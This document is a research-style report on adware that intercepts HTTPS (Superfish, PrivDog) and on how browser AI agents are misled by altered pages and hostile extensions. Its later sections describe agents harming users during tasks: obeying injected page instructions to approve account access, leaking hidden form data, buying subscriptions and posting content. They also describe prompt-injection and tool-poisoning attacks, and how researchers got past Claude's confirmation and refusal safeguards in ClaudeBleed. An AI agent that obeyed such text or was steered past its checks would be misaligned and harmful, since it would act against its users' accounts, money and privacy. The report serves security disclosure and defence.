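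Superfish was already the largest supplier of injected advertisements when Lenovo decided to preinstall its software. According to the FTC, Lenovo wanted the advertisements to appear in every browser on the laptop, including any that the buyer installed later. To do this, Superfish licensed an interception tool from Komodia and turned its program into a local proxy. Today, a requirement to cover every browser would also include a separate browser used by an agent.

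The program, VisualDiscovery, came with some laptops sold from August 2014. When a user moved the cursor over a picture of an owl pendant on Amazon, for example, the program showed similar pendants from Superfish's partners. Its proxy could read everything sent between the browser and websites. It sent Superfish only some of this data, including the addresses of pages the user visited, but Superfish could have collected more at any time.

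Buyers heard nothing about this before they paid. The first time they visited a shopping site, a pop-up described a way to find similar products and good prices, and closing it counted as consent. The pop-up had a small opt-out link, but using it only stopped the advertisements, while the proxy kept intercepting traffic.

#### One key for every laptop

Every affected laptop had the same root certificate and private key. A weak password protected the key, and researchers cracked it in less than an hour. With the key from one laptop, an attacker could make certificates that all the others would trust. Someone on the same network as a Lenovo owner could then pose as the owner's bank or email provider without triggering a warning.

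VisualDiscovery also failed to check sites' certificates properly before replacing them. If a fake site presented an invalid certificate, the proxy could replace it with one that looked valid to the browser, so the user saw no warning.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital rights group, reported 44,000 Superfish certificates, all signed by the same root, in a database it had built from volunteers' browsers. The number is a poor guide to how many people had Superfish, because a proxy makes a separate certificate for each site and the data came only from Firefox users who had installed a particular extension. The data did cast doubt on a theory that Firefox was safe because it keeps its own list of trusted roots. EFF later reported that Superfish added its certificate to that list as well.

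According to the FTC, more than 750,000 people in the United States bought a laptop with VisualDiscovery, and over half of them got the version that intercepted encrypted pages. A security researcher warned Lenovo in September 2014 about the software's problems with encrypted sites. In December, Lenovo began installing a version that did not intercept encrypted pages, but it kept shipping the old version and did not update the laptops it had already sold.

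Researchers published the details on 19 February 2015, and the US government's computer emergency team issued a warning the next day. CISA's *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing* noted that uninstalling Superfish did not remove its root certificate, so a laptop without the adware could still trust a certificate from anyone who had the key. Lenovo provided a tool that removed both the adware and the root certificate. Shops were still selling some affected laptops in June.

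It is unclear whether anyone exploited this. The company said it knew of no case, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tech firm to pay $3.5M in settlement over preloaded software*. The FTC's complaint mentions customers who reported bank or card fraud within months of buying their laptops, but it doesn't show that VisualDiscovery caused the fraud.

#### Komodia and PrivDog

EFF reported that researchers soon found Komodia's tool in more than a dozen other products, including parental controls and programs that promised privacy. In all of them, the tool tried to make the browser show a warning when a site's certificate was invalid, but an attacker could easily prevent the warning. EFF searched its database for certificates that Komodia should have rejected and found more than 1,600 entries, for sites that included Gmail, Amazon and several banks. Some were probably ordinary mistakes by the sites,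 but EFF thought it unlikely that all of them were, so real attacks may have taken place.

PrivDog was supposed to protect users' privacy by replacing advertisements from "untrusted" sources with others from a partner company. Some versions accepted every certificate, valid or not, and replaced it with one that the browser trusted. EFF had collected more than 17,000 certificates from PrivDog users and could not tell which, if any, came from an attack. The problem affected about 57,000 users, far fewer than Superfish did.

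#### The FTC's case against Lenovo

The FTC charged Lenovo with deceiving customers about what VisualDiscovery did, with unfairly preinstalling software that intercepted their traffic, and with failing to take reasonable security measures. Superfish had told Lenovo about the Komodia tool and warned that antivirus companies might flag it, but Lenovo approved it without asking for more information.

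Lenovo's 2017 settlement with the FTC requires it to get customers' clear consent before preinstalled software of this kind runs. For 20 years, it must also maintain a security programme, with outside audits, for most of its preloaded software (FTC). Lenovo paid the FTC nothing, because the agency can't fine a company for a first violation of the law it used (Consumerist, *Lenovo Gets Slap On Wrist From Feds Over Pre-Installed Ad Software*, 2017). It paid $3.5 million in a parallel settlement with 32 states (SecurityWeek, *Lenovo Settles FTC Charges Over Superfish Adware*), which is less than $5 for each laptop sold in the United States with the program.

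The order applies only to Lenovo, and it allows interception if the user consents. That consent matters less if the person who clicks "agree" doesn't understand what a root certificate is.

### How common interception was

Two large studies tried to measure how often something intercepts encrypted connections, and they disagree by more than a factor of ten.

O'Neill and colleagues measured interception from the user's side. They bought advertising space through Google and put a small Flash program in the advertisement. When the advertisement loaded, the program requested a website's certificate and sent the researchers the one it received, which they compared with the real one. They ran 2.9 million tests in January 2014 and another 12.3 million in October, for about $11,000 in total. In each round, 0.41% of the certificates didn't match.

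Around 70% of the substitute certificates in each round named a firewall product. Eight malware products accounted for more than 3,600 connections, including 610 from Superfish, four months before the scandal. Roughly one connection in 4,000 passed through a proxy whose certificates named one of these products. The true share may be higher, because a proxy's certificates can carry any name. The October round also concentrated on five countries, including China, where proxies intercepted 0.02% of connections, compared with 0.86% in the United States.

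Durumeric and colleagues measured interception from the website's side. A browser sends its name and version with each request, and it also has a characteristic way of opening an encrypted connection. A proxy usually passes on the browser's name but opens the connection in its own way, so the two don't match. The researchers looked for such mismatches in 7.75 billion connections:

| Where they measured | When | Intercepted |
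| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox's update servers | February 2016 | 4.0% |
| A group of popular shopping sites | August and September 2015 | 6.2% |
| Sites that use Cloudflare, US visitors only | May 2016 | 10.9% |

The Cloudflare figure is the least certain. It was 31% at first, probably because many bots pretend to be ordinary browsers, and the researchers had to filter the data heavily. They put the overall rate at 5% to 10%.

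They could not fully explain why their results differed from those of earlier studies. Two possible reasons are that Flash didn't run on most phones and that some adware may block Google's advertisements to make room for its own, which would have kept those computers out of O'Neill's sample. The results differ mainly for antivirus programs and company filters. On the shopping sites, malware such as Superfish accounted for only 1% of intercepted traffic, or around 6 in every 10,000 connections overall. That is not far from O'Neill's 1 in 4,000, although many of the proxies in both studies remained unidentified.

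Both rates are far below the 5.2% of page views in which Google found injected advertisements in 2014. Most injected ads probably reached pages in other ways, such as through extensions or code inside the browser. Neither study could detect browser process injection, because it leaves the certificate and the connection unchanged.

All these figures are about ten years old and shouldn't be read as current. Later researchers have looked at the root certificates themselves. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), a survey of measurement methods, lists a study that examined hidden roots between February and June 2020 using data from China's 360 Secure Browser.

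### Antivirus programs and company filters

Most interception in these studies came from software that someone had installed for protection. An antivirus program has to read a download to scan it for malware, and a parental filter needs similar access. Companies also inspect outgoing traffic to stop employees from leaking confidential files, and some have to keep records to meet industry standards. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020) identifies 19 situations in which access to unencrypted traffic is still useful.

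Many people accept these reasons. Ruoti and colleagues surveyed 1,976 people online after explaining how interception works. About 72% accepted its use by employers, schools and similar organisations, and 91% supported inspection if they were notified first. Without notice or consent, support was much lower, reaching only 48% even for employees on company computers. About 61% said they would think badly of a network's owner who intercepted traffic without telling them. By that standard, part of Lenovo's mistake was failing to tell users properly.

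Even proxies installed with good intentions can be insecure. They use the same technique as Superfish and have many of the same faults. Durumeric and colleagues tested security products in early 2016 and graded their connections from A, as secure as a modern browser's, to F, so weak that an attacker could intercept and decrypt them. Of 20 products for personal computers, 18 made connections less secure and 10 got an F. Of 12 appliances for company networks, 11 weakened security in their default settings and five got an F. O'Neill and colleagues found that one parental filter, Kurupira, turned untrusted certificates for Google and Gmail into trusted ones, much as PrivDog did. Bitdefender blocked the forged certificate in the same tests.

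Durumeric and colleagues found the same problem in real traffic when they compared each intercepted connection with the one the user's browser would have made by itself. On the shopping sites, interception made 27% of intercepted connections less secure, and 18% of all intercepted connections got an F. For Firefox updates, 66% were less secure and 37% got an F. (The paper's introduction gives higher figures for connections made less secure, including 97% for Firefox, but its detailed breakdown supports the figures given here.) Company appliances did worst, with an F for 58% of the connections that passed through them to the shopping sites.

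Interception improved 4% of the intercepted connections to the shopping sites and 14% of those to Cloudflare, mostly where the proxy connected in place of an outdated browser. The grades don't count any malware the products caught, so they measure the harm from interception without its main benefit. They also don't account for extra checks that browsers make and none of the products did, such as checking whether an authority has withdrawn a certificate.

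Traffic from an agent on an office computer is therefore more likely to pass through a company filter than through adware. The filter probably won't add false search results, but a badly built one can let an attacker add them.

Durumeric and colleagues urged antivirus makers to reconsider intercepting HTTPS, because their software runs on the user's computer and can already reach its files and the browser's memory. Several major products did not intercept HTTPS in the 2016 tests, including Microsoft's Windows Defender, Norton Security, McAfee and Malwarebytes.

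## What happens when an agent reads an altered page

A person sees an altered page on a screen, while an agent gets a version that other software has converted for the model. The conversion drops some of the information that might reveal the change.

### What the agent receives

Besides DOM text and screenshots, an agent may get the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers. It lists each control with its role and label, such as a button called "Add to basket". The harness, the code around the model, gives each element in the text a number. The model replies with an action and a number, and the harness performs the action. An agent that works from screenshots gives a position on the screen instead of a number.

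Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that the versions of a page an agent can read all exist for other purposes. People look at the rendered page, scripts use the DOM, and assistive technology uses the accessibility tree. None of these identifies which party supplied each element, although a web page is rarely the work of one party. Iqbal cites figures showing that 92% of pages include third-party content and that half of the top thousand sites draw on at least 66 outside parties. An advertisement and the shop's own checkout button both reach the model as text.

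Converting the page into a screenshot or a single block of text also removes the boundaries between frames. A frame is a page embedded in another page, such as an advertisement or a payment form, and the browser stops scripts in one frame from reading a frame from another origin.

The harness can't simply get the missing information from the browser, because the browser treats anything a third party's script adds to a page as the site's own. Iqbal built a tool that recorded which script had created or changed each element and ran it on 1,270 real pages. The browser's usual method attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself. Chrome's agent hides frames that come from origins unrelated to the task, but anything a script writes into the main page passes that check, and the ad-injecting extensions of 2014 worked by putting a script into the main page. Iqbal's figure doesn't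 measure adware, though, because the study assumed an uncompromised browser. Its third parties were companies that the sites had let in, directly or through other third parties.

A person also relies on cues besides the words, such as a panel that clashes with the rest of the shop's design, covers something else, or appears a second after the page has loaded. Text from the DOM loses nearly all of these cues. A screenshot keeps the design but doesn't show where a link leads, which a person can check by hovering over it.

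### How products differ

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven products in late January and early February 2026. Their test pages contained short facts, such as which animals a fictional Alice likes. They put some of these in frames, other tabs or hidden elements, and the agents' answers showed which ones they had read. They tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, both with and without its agent mode:

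| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads hidden elements | Reads a masked password | Types into pages when the user asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Yes | No | After switching to agent mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
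| Copilot in Edge | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

All the agents read the page as the signed-in user sees it, including the parts below the edge of the screen, but they had little else in common. Copilot ignored frames but freely read several tabs from different sites at once. Brave, Gemini and Claude did not read other tabs unless the user included them. Only Claude ran its own JavaScript in pages, even inside frames from other sites.

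Firefox was the most cautious. It sent the model the main page's text when the user clicked a button, showed the user what it had sent, and left out frames. These measures give little protection against adware that edits the main page, because Firefox would send the added text too.

The same alteration may therefore reach one agent but not another. Claude could read text in a hidden element on the test pages, but Gemini apparently couldn't. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not always tell whether a product was unable to read something or its model had declined to. A refusal is weaker protection than an inability to read the text, because different wording may get around it.

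The researchers also tested whether agents would act on text in a page when the user asked them to do what the page said. Atlas in agent mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The researchers then demonstrated data theft across origins with Atlas. In one version, the main page took content from a frame embedded in it. In another, the embedded frame, which is where an advertisement would be, took content from the page around it. Gemini, Claude and Comet had the access that such an attack requires, but the researchers had no working prompt injection for them and didn't try to develop one. They reported the findings to all the vendors. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged them, while OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full prompt injection attack.

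Some agents also carried information from one site to another through their chat history. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed animals from pages it had read much earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that an agent could likewise repeat a false bank telephone number from a phishing page after losing track of where the number came from. Presumably an agent could also repeat text that adware had added, even after the user has removed the adware.

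The table describes early 2026, and some of it is out of date. OpenAI has shut down Atlas, and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can now click and type in Edge. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised users to avoid these products for now.

### An illustration: the $95 "best offer"

In this invented example, a shop sells a pair of headphones for $80. Adware on the user's computer adds a panel headed "Best offer" to the shop's page, showing the same headphones at $95 from another seller. The adware's operator earns a commission on each sale.

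A person looking at the page would probably see both prices. They might notice that the panel doesn't match the rest of the shop, or ignore the panel out of habit. Some people would still click on it, as Superfish's earnings showed.

An agent that reads text gets a list that includes the headphones, $80, "Add to basket", "Best offer", $95 and "Buy now". If the user asked for the lowest price, the agent only has to compare the two prices. If the user said "buy these headphones", the text doesn't show that the recommendation came from someone other than the shop. The panel's link may lead to a different site, but this is a weak clue because many shops also sell through partners.

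An agent that works from a screenshot sees the panel much as a person does. If the panel covers the shop's own price of $80, that agent sees only the panel's $95, but an agent that reads text may still find the $80 in the DOM. If the whole panel is a picture, an agent that reads only text may miss it.

The agent might now wrongly tell the user that the best price is $95, even if it has no permission to click on anything. It might buy the headphones at $95, which costs the user an extra $15 but is still the kind of action the user requested. Or the panel might contain an instruction to do something else, such as change the user's account settings, and the agent might follow it. This can do much more harm because the instruction isn't limited to the headphones or even to the shop.

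### Wrong beliefs and wrong purchases

Much of the evidence on how agents respond to advertisements comes from research on marketing and online shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The agent got a screenshot and chose one product to buy. They created 500 versions of the page for each type of product, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings and labels.

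Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored" and more likely to choose one labelled "Overall Pick". *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) suggests that agents may discount conventional advertising labels and give more weight to signals that look organic or authoritative. If so, an injected panel that says "Best offer" and has no advertising label might be quite effective at influencing an agent's choice.

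The agents also favoured products in the top row. Using a statistical model that accounted for labels, price, rating and number of reviews, the researchers estimated how much more likely each agent was to choose the upper of two otherwise identical products in the same column. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose the upper product as the lower one, GPT-4.1 about 2.8 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 1.4 times. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference. Adware could exploit this preference because it controls where its panel appears on an altered page.

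A lower price gives the user some protection. In a separate test, one product was cheaper than seven identical ones. GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time when the difference was small. Older models did worse. With a 1% discount, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in more than 63% of runs and GPT-4o in more than 25%. A 10% discount greatly reduced these errors. The $80 headphones are about 16% cheaper than those in the panel, so an agent that sees both prices would probably choose correctly if nothing else differed, but the panel's label and position favour the more expensive pair.

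The user's wording can matter more than the advertisement. Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, gave agents ten holiday booking requests, ten times each, on a mock hotel site where a banner promoted a Paris hotel at €202 a night. When the request included "cheap" or "cheapest", GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose a hotel at €139 in 90% to 100% of runs. But across all 100 runs per agent, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked banners 59 times, OpenAI's Operator 47 times and Gemini 2.0 Flash 29 times. These clicks weren't necessarily mistakes, since the advertised hotel suited many of the requests, but they show that agents use advertisements as a source of information when the request allows it.

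Advertisements also influenced what the agents told the user. The researchers tracked ten words and phrases from the banner, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers contained about 36% of them on average. When the researchers replaced the text banner with a picture, Claude often found the same hotel in the ordinary listings but still gave the banner's content as a reason for its choice.

Whether an agent notices an advertisement depends heavily on how it reads the page. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, tested the same models on a copy of an Austrian news site, using an open-source agent framework that relies mainly on the DOM. None of the models clicked side banners whose "Order now" button was only part of the picture, so some old-fashioned adware banners may have little effect on agents that read text. When a real button was placed over the banner, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7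 Sonnet each clicked in 7 of 10 runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 5. When descriptive text was placed off the screen, where a person wouldn't see it, they clicked in 10, 9 and 10 runs respectively. Operator, which works from screenshots, didn't click the side banners in any of the versions it saw.

The same study found a clearer case of unwanted spending. The researchers gave the agents made-up card details and asked them to enter any competition they found on the site, without mentioning payment. Entry required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each bought one in all 10 runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash bought one in 7. None of the three bought a subscription just to read an article behind a paywall, and none accepted a cookie notice that used crude pressure tactics. The agents seem to have paid when the page required payment to finish the task. Operator refused the competition task,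 and it normally pauses for the user's approval before a purchase.

Pop-ups were even more effective in an older test. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, added pop-ups to two standard test environments for agents. The agents, built on vision-language models of the time, clicked them 86% of the time on average, and their success at the original tasks fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups didn't help, and neither did adding an advertising notice. The researchers designed these pop-ups to attract agents, so ordinary ones would probably get fewer clicks. The figures are also two years old, which makes them weak evidence about current models.

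If adware sends the browser to another site, the user may face worse problems than the price. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation.

### Data sent to hidden fields and false tools

An agent can also give away the user's data while doing exactly what the user asked. For *AI, Fill This Form*, dos Santos, Terada and colleagues created 100 web pages, each with a form that appeared to ask only for an email address. The pages also contained "ghost fields", which were in the DOM but invisible to the user. None of the pages contained instructions to the agent. The user gave the agent invented personal data and asked it to fill in the form.

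The researchers ran all 100 pages with each of three models in Claude in Chrome, in a mode that lets the agent act without asking for approval. The table shows how often the agent sent all of the hidden data, with 20 runs per model for each type:

| Model | Identity details | Work details | Location | API keys and similar secrets | Cryptocurrency wallet details | All types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
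| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 19% |

More capable models did better, but mostly by recognising sensitive data. Sonnet and Opus never sent all of the hidden data when it consisted of keys or wallet details, but they often put an ordinary home address into a field that the user couldn't see. Full leaks rose to 45% for Sonnet and 39% for Opus when the user pasted the data into the chat, compared with less than 12% when the agent fetched it from a PDF or a web page. The researchers suggest that the agents may have taken the pasting as permission to use the data.

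A page can also mislead an agent through the tools it offers. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website give agents a list of functions, such as "apply coupon" or "check out", so they don't have to find the right buttons. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if a third party's script on the same page changes that list. This could be an advertising script or an injection library that adware adds to the page.

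The researchers used four tasks: saving an article, emailing a sales report, paying for a shopping basket and updating a graphics driver. In one attack, the script replaced a real tool with its own before the session began. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all used the false tool and sent it task data in 100% of runs. When the script replaced the tool during the task, the rate was still 100% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 82% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents completed only 17% to 18% of the tasks, so many users would presumably have noticed that something was wrong. The researchers attribute the low completion rate to the design of their false tools and don't expect it to hold for every attack of this kind.

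In another attack, the script left the real tools alone and added one that it described as a required step. GPT-5.4 used it in 78% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 38%. This time, the agents completed 81% of the tasks, so the user might have had no reason to suspect a leak. None of the models used the extra tool when it had a neutral name and description.

Better models may help with a misleading description, because the description gives them something to be suspicious of. They help much less with a replaced tool. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed every time in that test, and the newer models were no better when the tool was replaced before the session, because the tool list was already false when they started to reason.

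Lee and colleagues ran these tests with a software substitute for WebMCP instead of Chrome's own version, and ran the agent outside the browser, so the rates might be different in Chrome.

### Obeyed instructions

In Hossen's experiments, a note on a page led agents to grant access to the user's account. The results are among the strongest evidence that agents obey text they find. In June 2026, all 73 attacks run without a defence succeeded, 55 against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18 against GPT-5.5. The agent approved access in 53 of them, and the other 20 concerned billing events. The agents read the pages as text, without screenshots.

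Warnings on the approval page made no difference. In all 53 approvals, the page displayed a code containing the word "privileged". Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the request just as often on a version of the page that also asked the reader to review the details before approving.

The success rate of 100% applies to a direct note in the main part of the page. Hossen also tried other models and a less direct note in small print, on a version of the pages that made the parties' roles more obvious:

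| Model | Direct note | Less direct note in small print |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

These samples are small, but they show how much the result depends on the model and the wording. Hossen also told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval. It still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs on the main test pages and 1 of 10 on the pages with more obvious roles.

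Naming the exact account when authorising access may help with some models. In one test, the user authorised access to one account, but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the page's account in all 5 runs, while GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and didn't approve anything in any of its 8 runs.

An injected instruction can also have an effect when the agent fails to carry it out. In 53 further runs, the service had a check that blocked the approval, but in 49 of them the agent's final report listed approving the request as a next step for the reader. A user who trusts the report might then grant the access themselves on the real page.

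The older study *Mind the Web* shows a wider range of harmful actions. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a site about European cities, posted comments on it that looked like helpful advice for completing an agent's task, and then asked agents to summarise the page. One agent, which ran as an extension in the user's browser, joined the attacker's video call with the camera and microphone on. It also posted a damaging confession on the user's Twitter account. OpenAI's Operator usually asked before it submitted anything, but it posted an embarrassing comment after the user had told it to handle the whole task alone.

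The researchers tested an open-source agent with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running 20 trials for each model and type of attack. Attacks that stopped the task or sent the agent to another site succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. Those that leaked a local file or posted on social media succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. The researchers sometimes reworded the more complex attacks to suit a particular model, so some of these rates are for text that they had adjusted until it worked. Both models are also old now.

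An attacker may not need text. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for steering agents built on open-source models with a single picture in an advertising slot. The picture looks ordinary to people.

### From these tests to adware

In all of these experiments, the altered content came from the page's owner, a visitor who posted on it, an advertiser or a third party's script, rather than from software on the user's computer. Nobody appears to have published a test of a browser agent on a machine with real adware, so applying these results to adware is an inference.

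Part of that inference is strong. If adware puts the same words in the same place on a page, the agent receives the same input as it did in the experiment, with nothing to show where the words came from, so there is no obvious reason for the model to respond differently. Adware can also put text in more places than the attackers in *Mind the Web*, who could write only in the comments. By editing the DOM, it can add text beside a shop's price or inside a bank's menu. The work on WebMCP is the closest match, because an injection library is a foreign script running in the page, like the attacker's script in that study.

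The advertising tests also apply reasonably well to injected ads. Superfish matched its offers to the page, so they were at least sometimes relevant to what the user wanted, and relevance seems to be why the agents in the hotel study attended to banners.

For an agent to carry out an instruction from adware, the agent has to visit a page that the adware has altered, the alteration has to include an instruction that reaches the model, the model has to follow it, and the website has to accept the resulting action. The probability of harm on a given visit is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The experiments mainly measure the third step, so their success rates don't measure the overall risk. The best figure for the first step is Google's 2014 measurement of ad injection, which is too old to use.

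The second step has the least evidence behind it. Researchers have described adware that adds banners, false search results and changed links, all of which work on people. They have not measured how often, if ever, it adds instructions for AI agents. Iqbal cites reports of live websites with text aimed at agents, so some people are clearly trying this, but those reports don't cover adware. Even without such instructions, an ordinary misleading advertisement may be enough to lead an agent to a wrong belief or a wrong purchase. Those are the more likely problems with adware as researchers have described it so far.

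Adware may also need the agent less than the attackers in these studies did. Iqbal excluded attacks that a script could carry out alone, and Hossen excluded attackers who control the browser. A script in the headphone shop's page can read what the user types there and may be able to submit the shop's forms, even without an agent.

The script normally can't read the user's chat with the agent or the contents of another site. The ghost-field study shows how an agent might expose details from the chat. The user pastes an address and an identity number into the chat, the agent types them into the page, and any script that can read the page can then read them. In Hossen's study, the agent started on a page where the attacker could write and went to a service the attacker had no access to. An extension with permission for only one shop could gain a good deal from an agent that does either of these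 things, while a proxy that already reads all of the user's traffic would gain much less.

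## How extensions can command the assistant or alter its messages

To misuse an agent through an altered page, adware has to add content that deceives the model. An extension may not need to do this. Researchers have shown that extensions can send an assistant commands that appear to come from its maker or its user rather than from a page.

### One trusted page

Five assistants that researchers attacked in 2026 share a design that The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes as a "brain" and a "body". The brain runs on the company's servers and sends commands to the body, a component in the browser. Depending on the product, the body can view the screen, open files, use the camera or act on websites. The commands reach it through a single web page owned by the company, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome or perplexity.ai for Comet.

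Browsers let extensions change web pages but not command the browser itself. These assistants, however, let a web page control a more powerful component, so an extension that can change that page may indirectly gain powers the browser would not grant it.

According to Unit 42, an extension can easily run its own code in the Gemini website when the user opens it in an ordinary tab, and Chrome allows this by design. The extension gains no special powers because a site in a tab has none. But when Chrome loads the same site in its Gemini panel, it gives the site access to local files, the camera and the screen, so an extension's ability to run code there is a security flaw.

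### The Gemini panel flaw

To exploit this flaw, an attacker needed an extension in the user's Chrome with a common permission, one that ad blockers use to change network requests. The user also had to open the Gemini panel. Unit 42 showed that the extension could then run its own code in the panel and do the following:

- switch on the camera and microphone without asking the user
- read files and folders on the computer
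- take screenshots of any tab showing an HTTPS site
- show a phishing page in the panel, which users have good reason to trust

Unit 42 told Google about the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. It became public in March under the name GlicJack. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-0628, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity 8.8 out of 10, according to The Hacker News.

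Chrome had given the panel these powers so that Gemini could help the user. The extension used them without having to manipulate the model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped it.

### BragJack

In September 2026 Gal Weizman of Forever Security, an endpoint security company, published BragJack, which extended the idea to four more products. The extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change network traffic. All of the attacks were demonstrations by researchers, with none seen in the wild, and each required the attacker's extension to be running in the browser already. The Hacker News lists what Forever Security achieved:

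| Product | Read local files | Use camera and microphone | Take screenshots | Command the agent | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fixed in January 2026; $7,000 bounty |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | $7,000 bounty |
| Microsoft Edge | No | No | No | Yes | Fixed in July 2026; $5,000 bounty |
| Opera Neon | No | No | No | Yes | $900 bounty |
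| Claude in Chrome | No | No | No | Yes | $600 bounty |

Comet did worst because Perplexity had built the whole browser around its agent and given the agent broad powers. An extension that took control of the agent could read any file on the computer and see the user's browsing history. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that BragJack could also make an agent summarise the user's emails and send them to the attacker.

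The "No" for commanding Chrome's agent applies to the panel the researchers tested. Now that Chrome has auto browse, a similar flaw might let an extension command the agent too.

The sources are less clear about what the user had to do. The Hacker News mentions a single click in its text, but its table lists all five attacks as needing no clicks. In Unit 42's account of the Chrome case, the user had to open Gemini, which Gemini users do anyway.

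The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE numbers and are based on Forever Security's own account. The three companies paid bounties, which suggests that they accepted the reports but doesn't show that they fixed the flaws.

Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July in version 150.0.4078.48. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-55945 Microsoft Edge (Chromium-based) Information Disclosure Vulnerability* says customers need to take action, presumably by installing the update. INCIBE's public database entry, *CVE-2026-55945* (2026), rates the flaw 4.2 out of 10 and describes a timing error that could let an authorised attacker disclose information locally. The main thing Forever Security demonstrated on Edge was that an extension could command the agent, but the description mentions neither extensions nor AI, so an administrator who read only that could easily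 underrate the flaw.

### The flaw in Claude's extension

Claude in Chrome, itself an extension, accepted messages from claude.ai, Anthropic's website, without checking who had put the sending script there. LayerX (2026), a browser security company, found that another extension could use a script on that site to give Claude tasks, although Chrome should stop other extensions from commanding it. This flaw became known as ClaudeBleed. LayerX stresses that the attacking extension needed no special permissions, though it did have to be able to run on claude.ai.

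In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copied source code from a private GitHub repository, and sent an email on the attacker's behalf. In another demonstration, it summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address, and then deleted the sent message. Claude used the user's logins for all of this.

LayerX had to get around two of Claude's safeguards. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but the attacking extension could also supply it, because Claude did not firmly tie an approval to a particular action. Claude also consistently refused some requests, such as sharing an organisation's Drive files with outsiders. LayerX got past these refusals by changing the page so that Claude mistook a sharing button for something harmless. The extension presumably needed access to that page as well as to claude.ai,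 so one confined to claude.ai might not have succeeded.

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the issue and that the next release would remove the affected part. According to LayerX, the version released on 6 May left that part in place and added approval requests in Claude's side panel, where other extensions can't click on them.

The fix helped people who had Claude ask before acting, but not those who had chosen to let it act without asking, the mode that dos Santos and colleagues used in their tests with hidden form fields. LayerX also found a way to start a session that behaved like that mode when the user hadn't chosen it, and so called the fix partial.

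Udinmwen (2026), in *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*, reported in July that another company, Manifold Security, could still push Claude into tasks involving Gmail and calendars, even though it had alerted Anthropic several times. BragJack included Claude in Chrome two months later. The three reports may not describe exactly the same flaw, but they suggest that Anthropic found it hard to separate its own instructions from those of other extensions.

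### From a web page to the whole computer

In a later case, an extension could command an agent outside the browser. Claude Desktop is an app whose agent can run commands on the computer, and its Dispatch feature lets people send it tasks from their phone. Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* on 4 November 2026 that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. An extension that controlled the site could therefore send tasks to the desktop agent as if it were the user.

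The extension had to be able to run scripts on claude.ai. The user had to be signed in to both the site and the desktop app with Dispatch turned on, and the computer had to be awake with the app open, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026).

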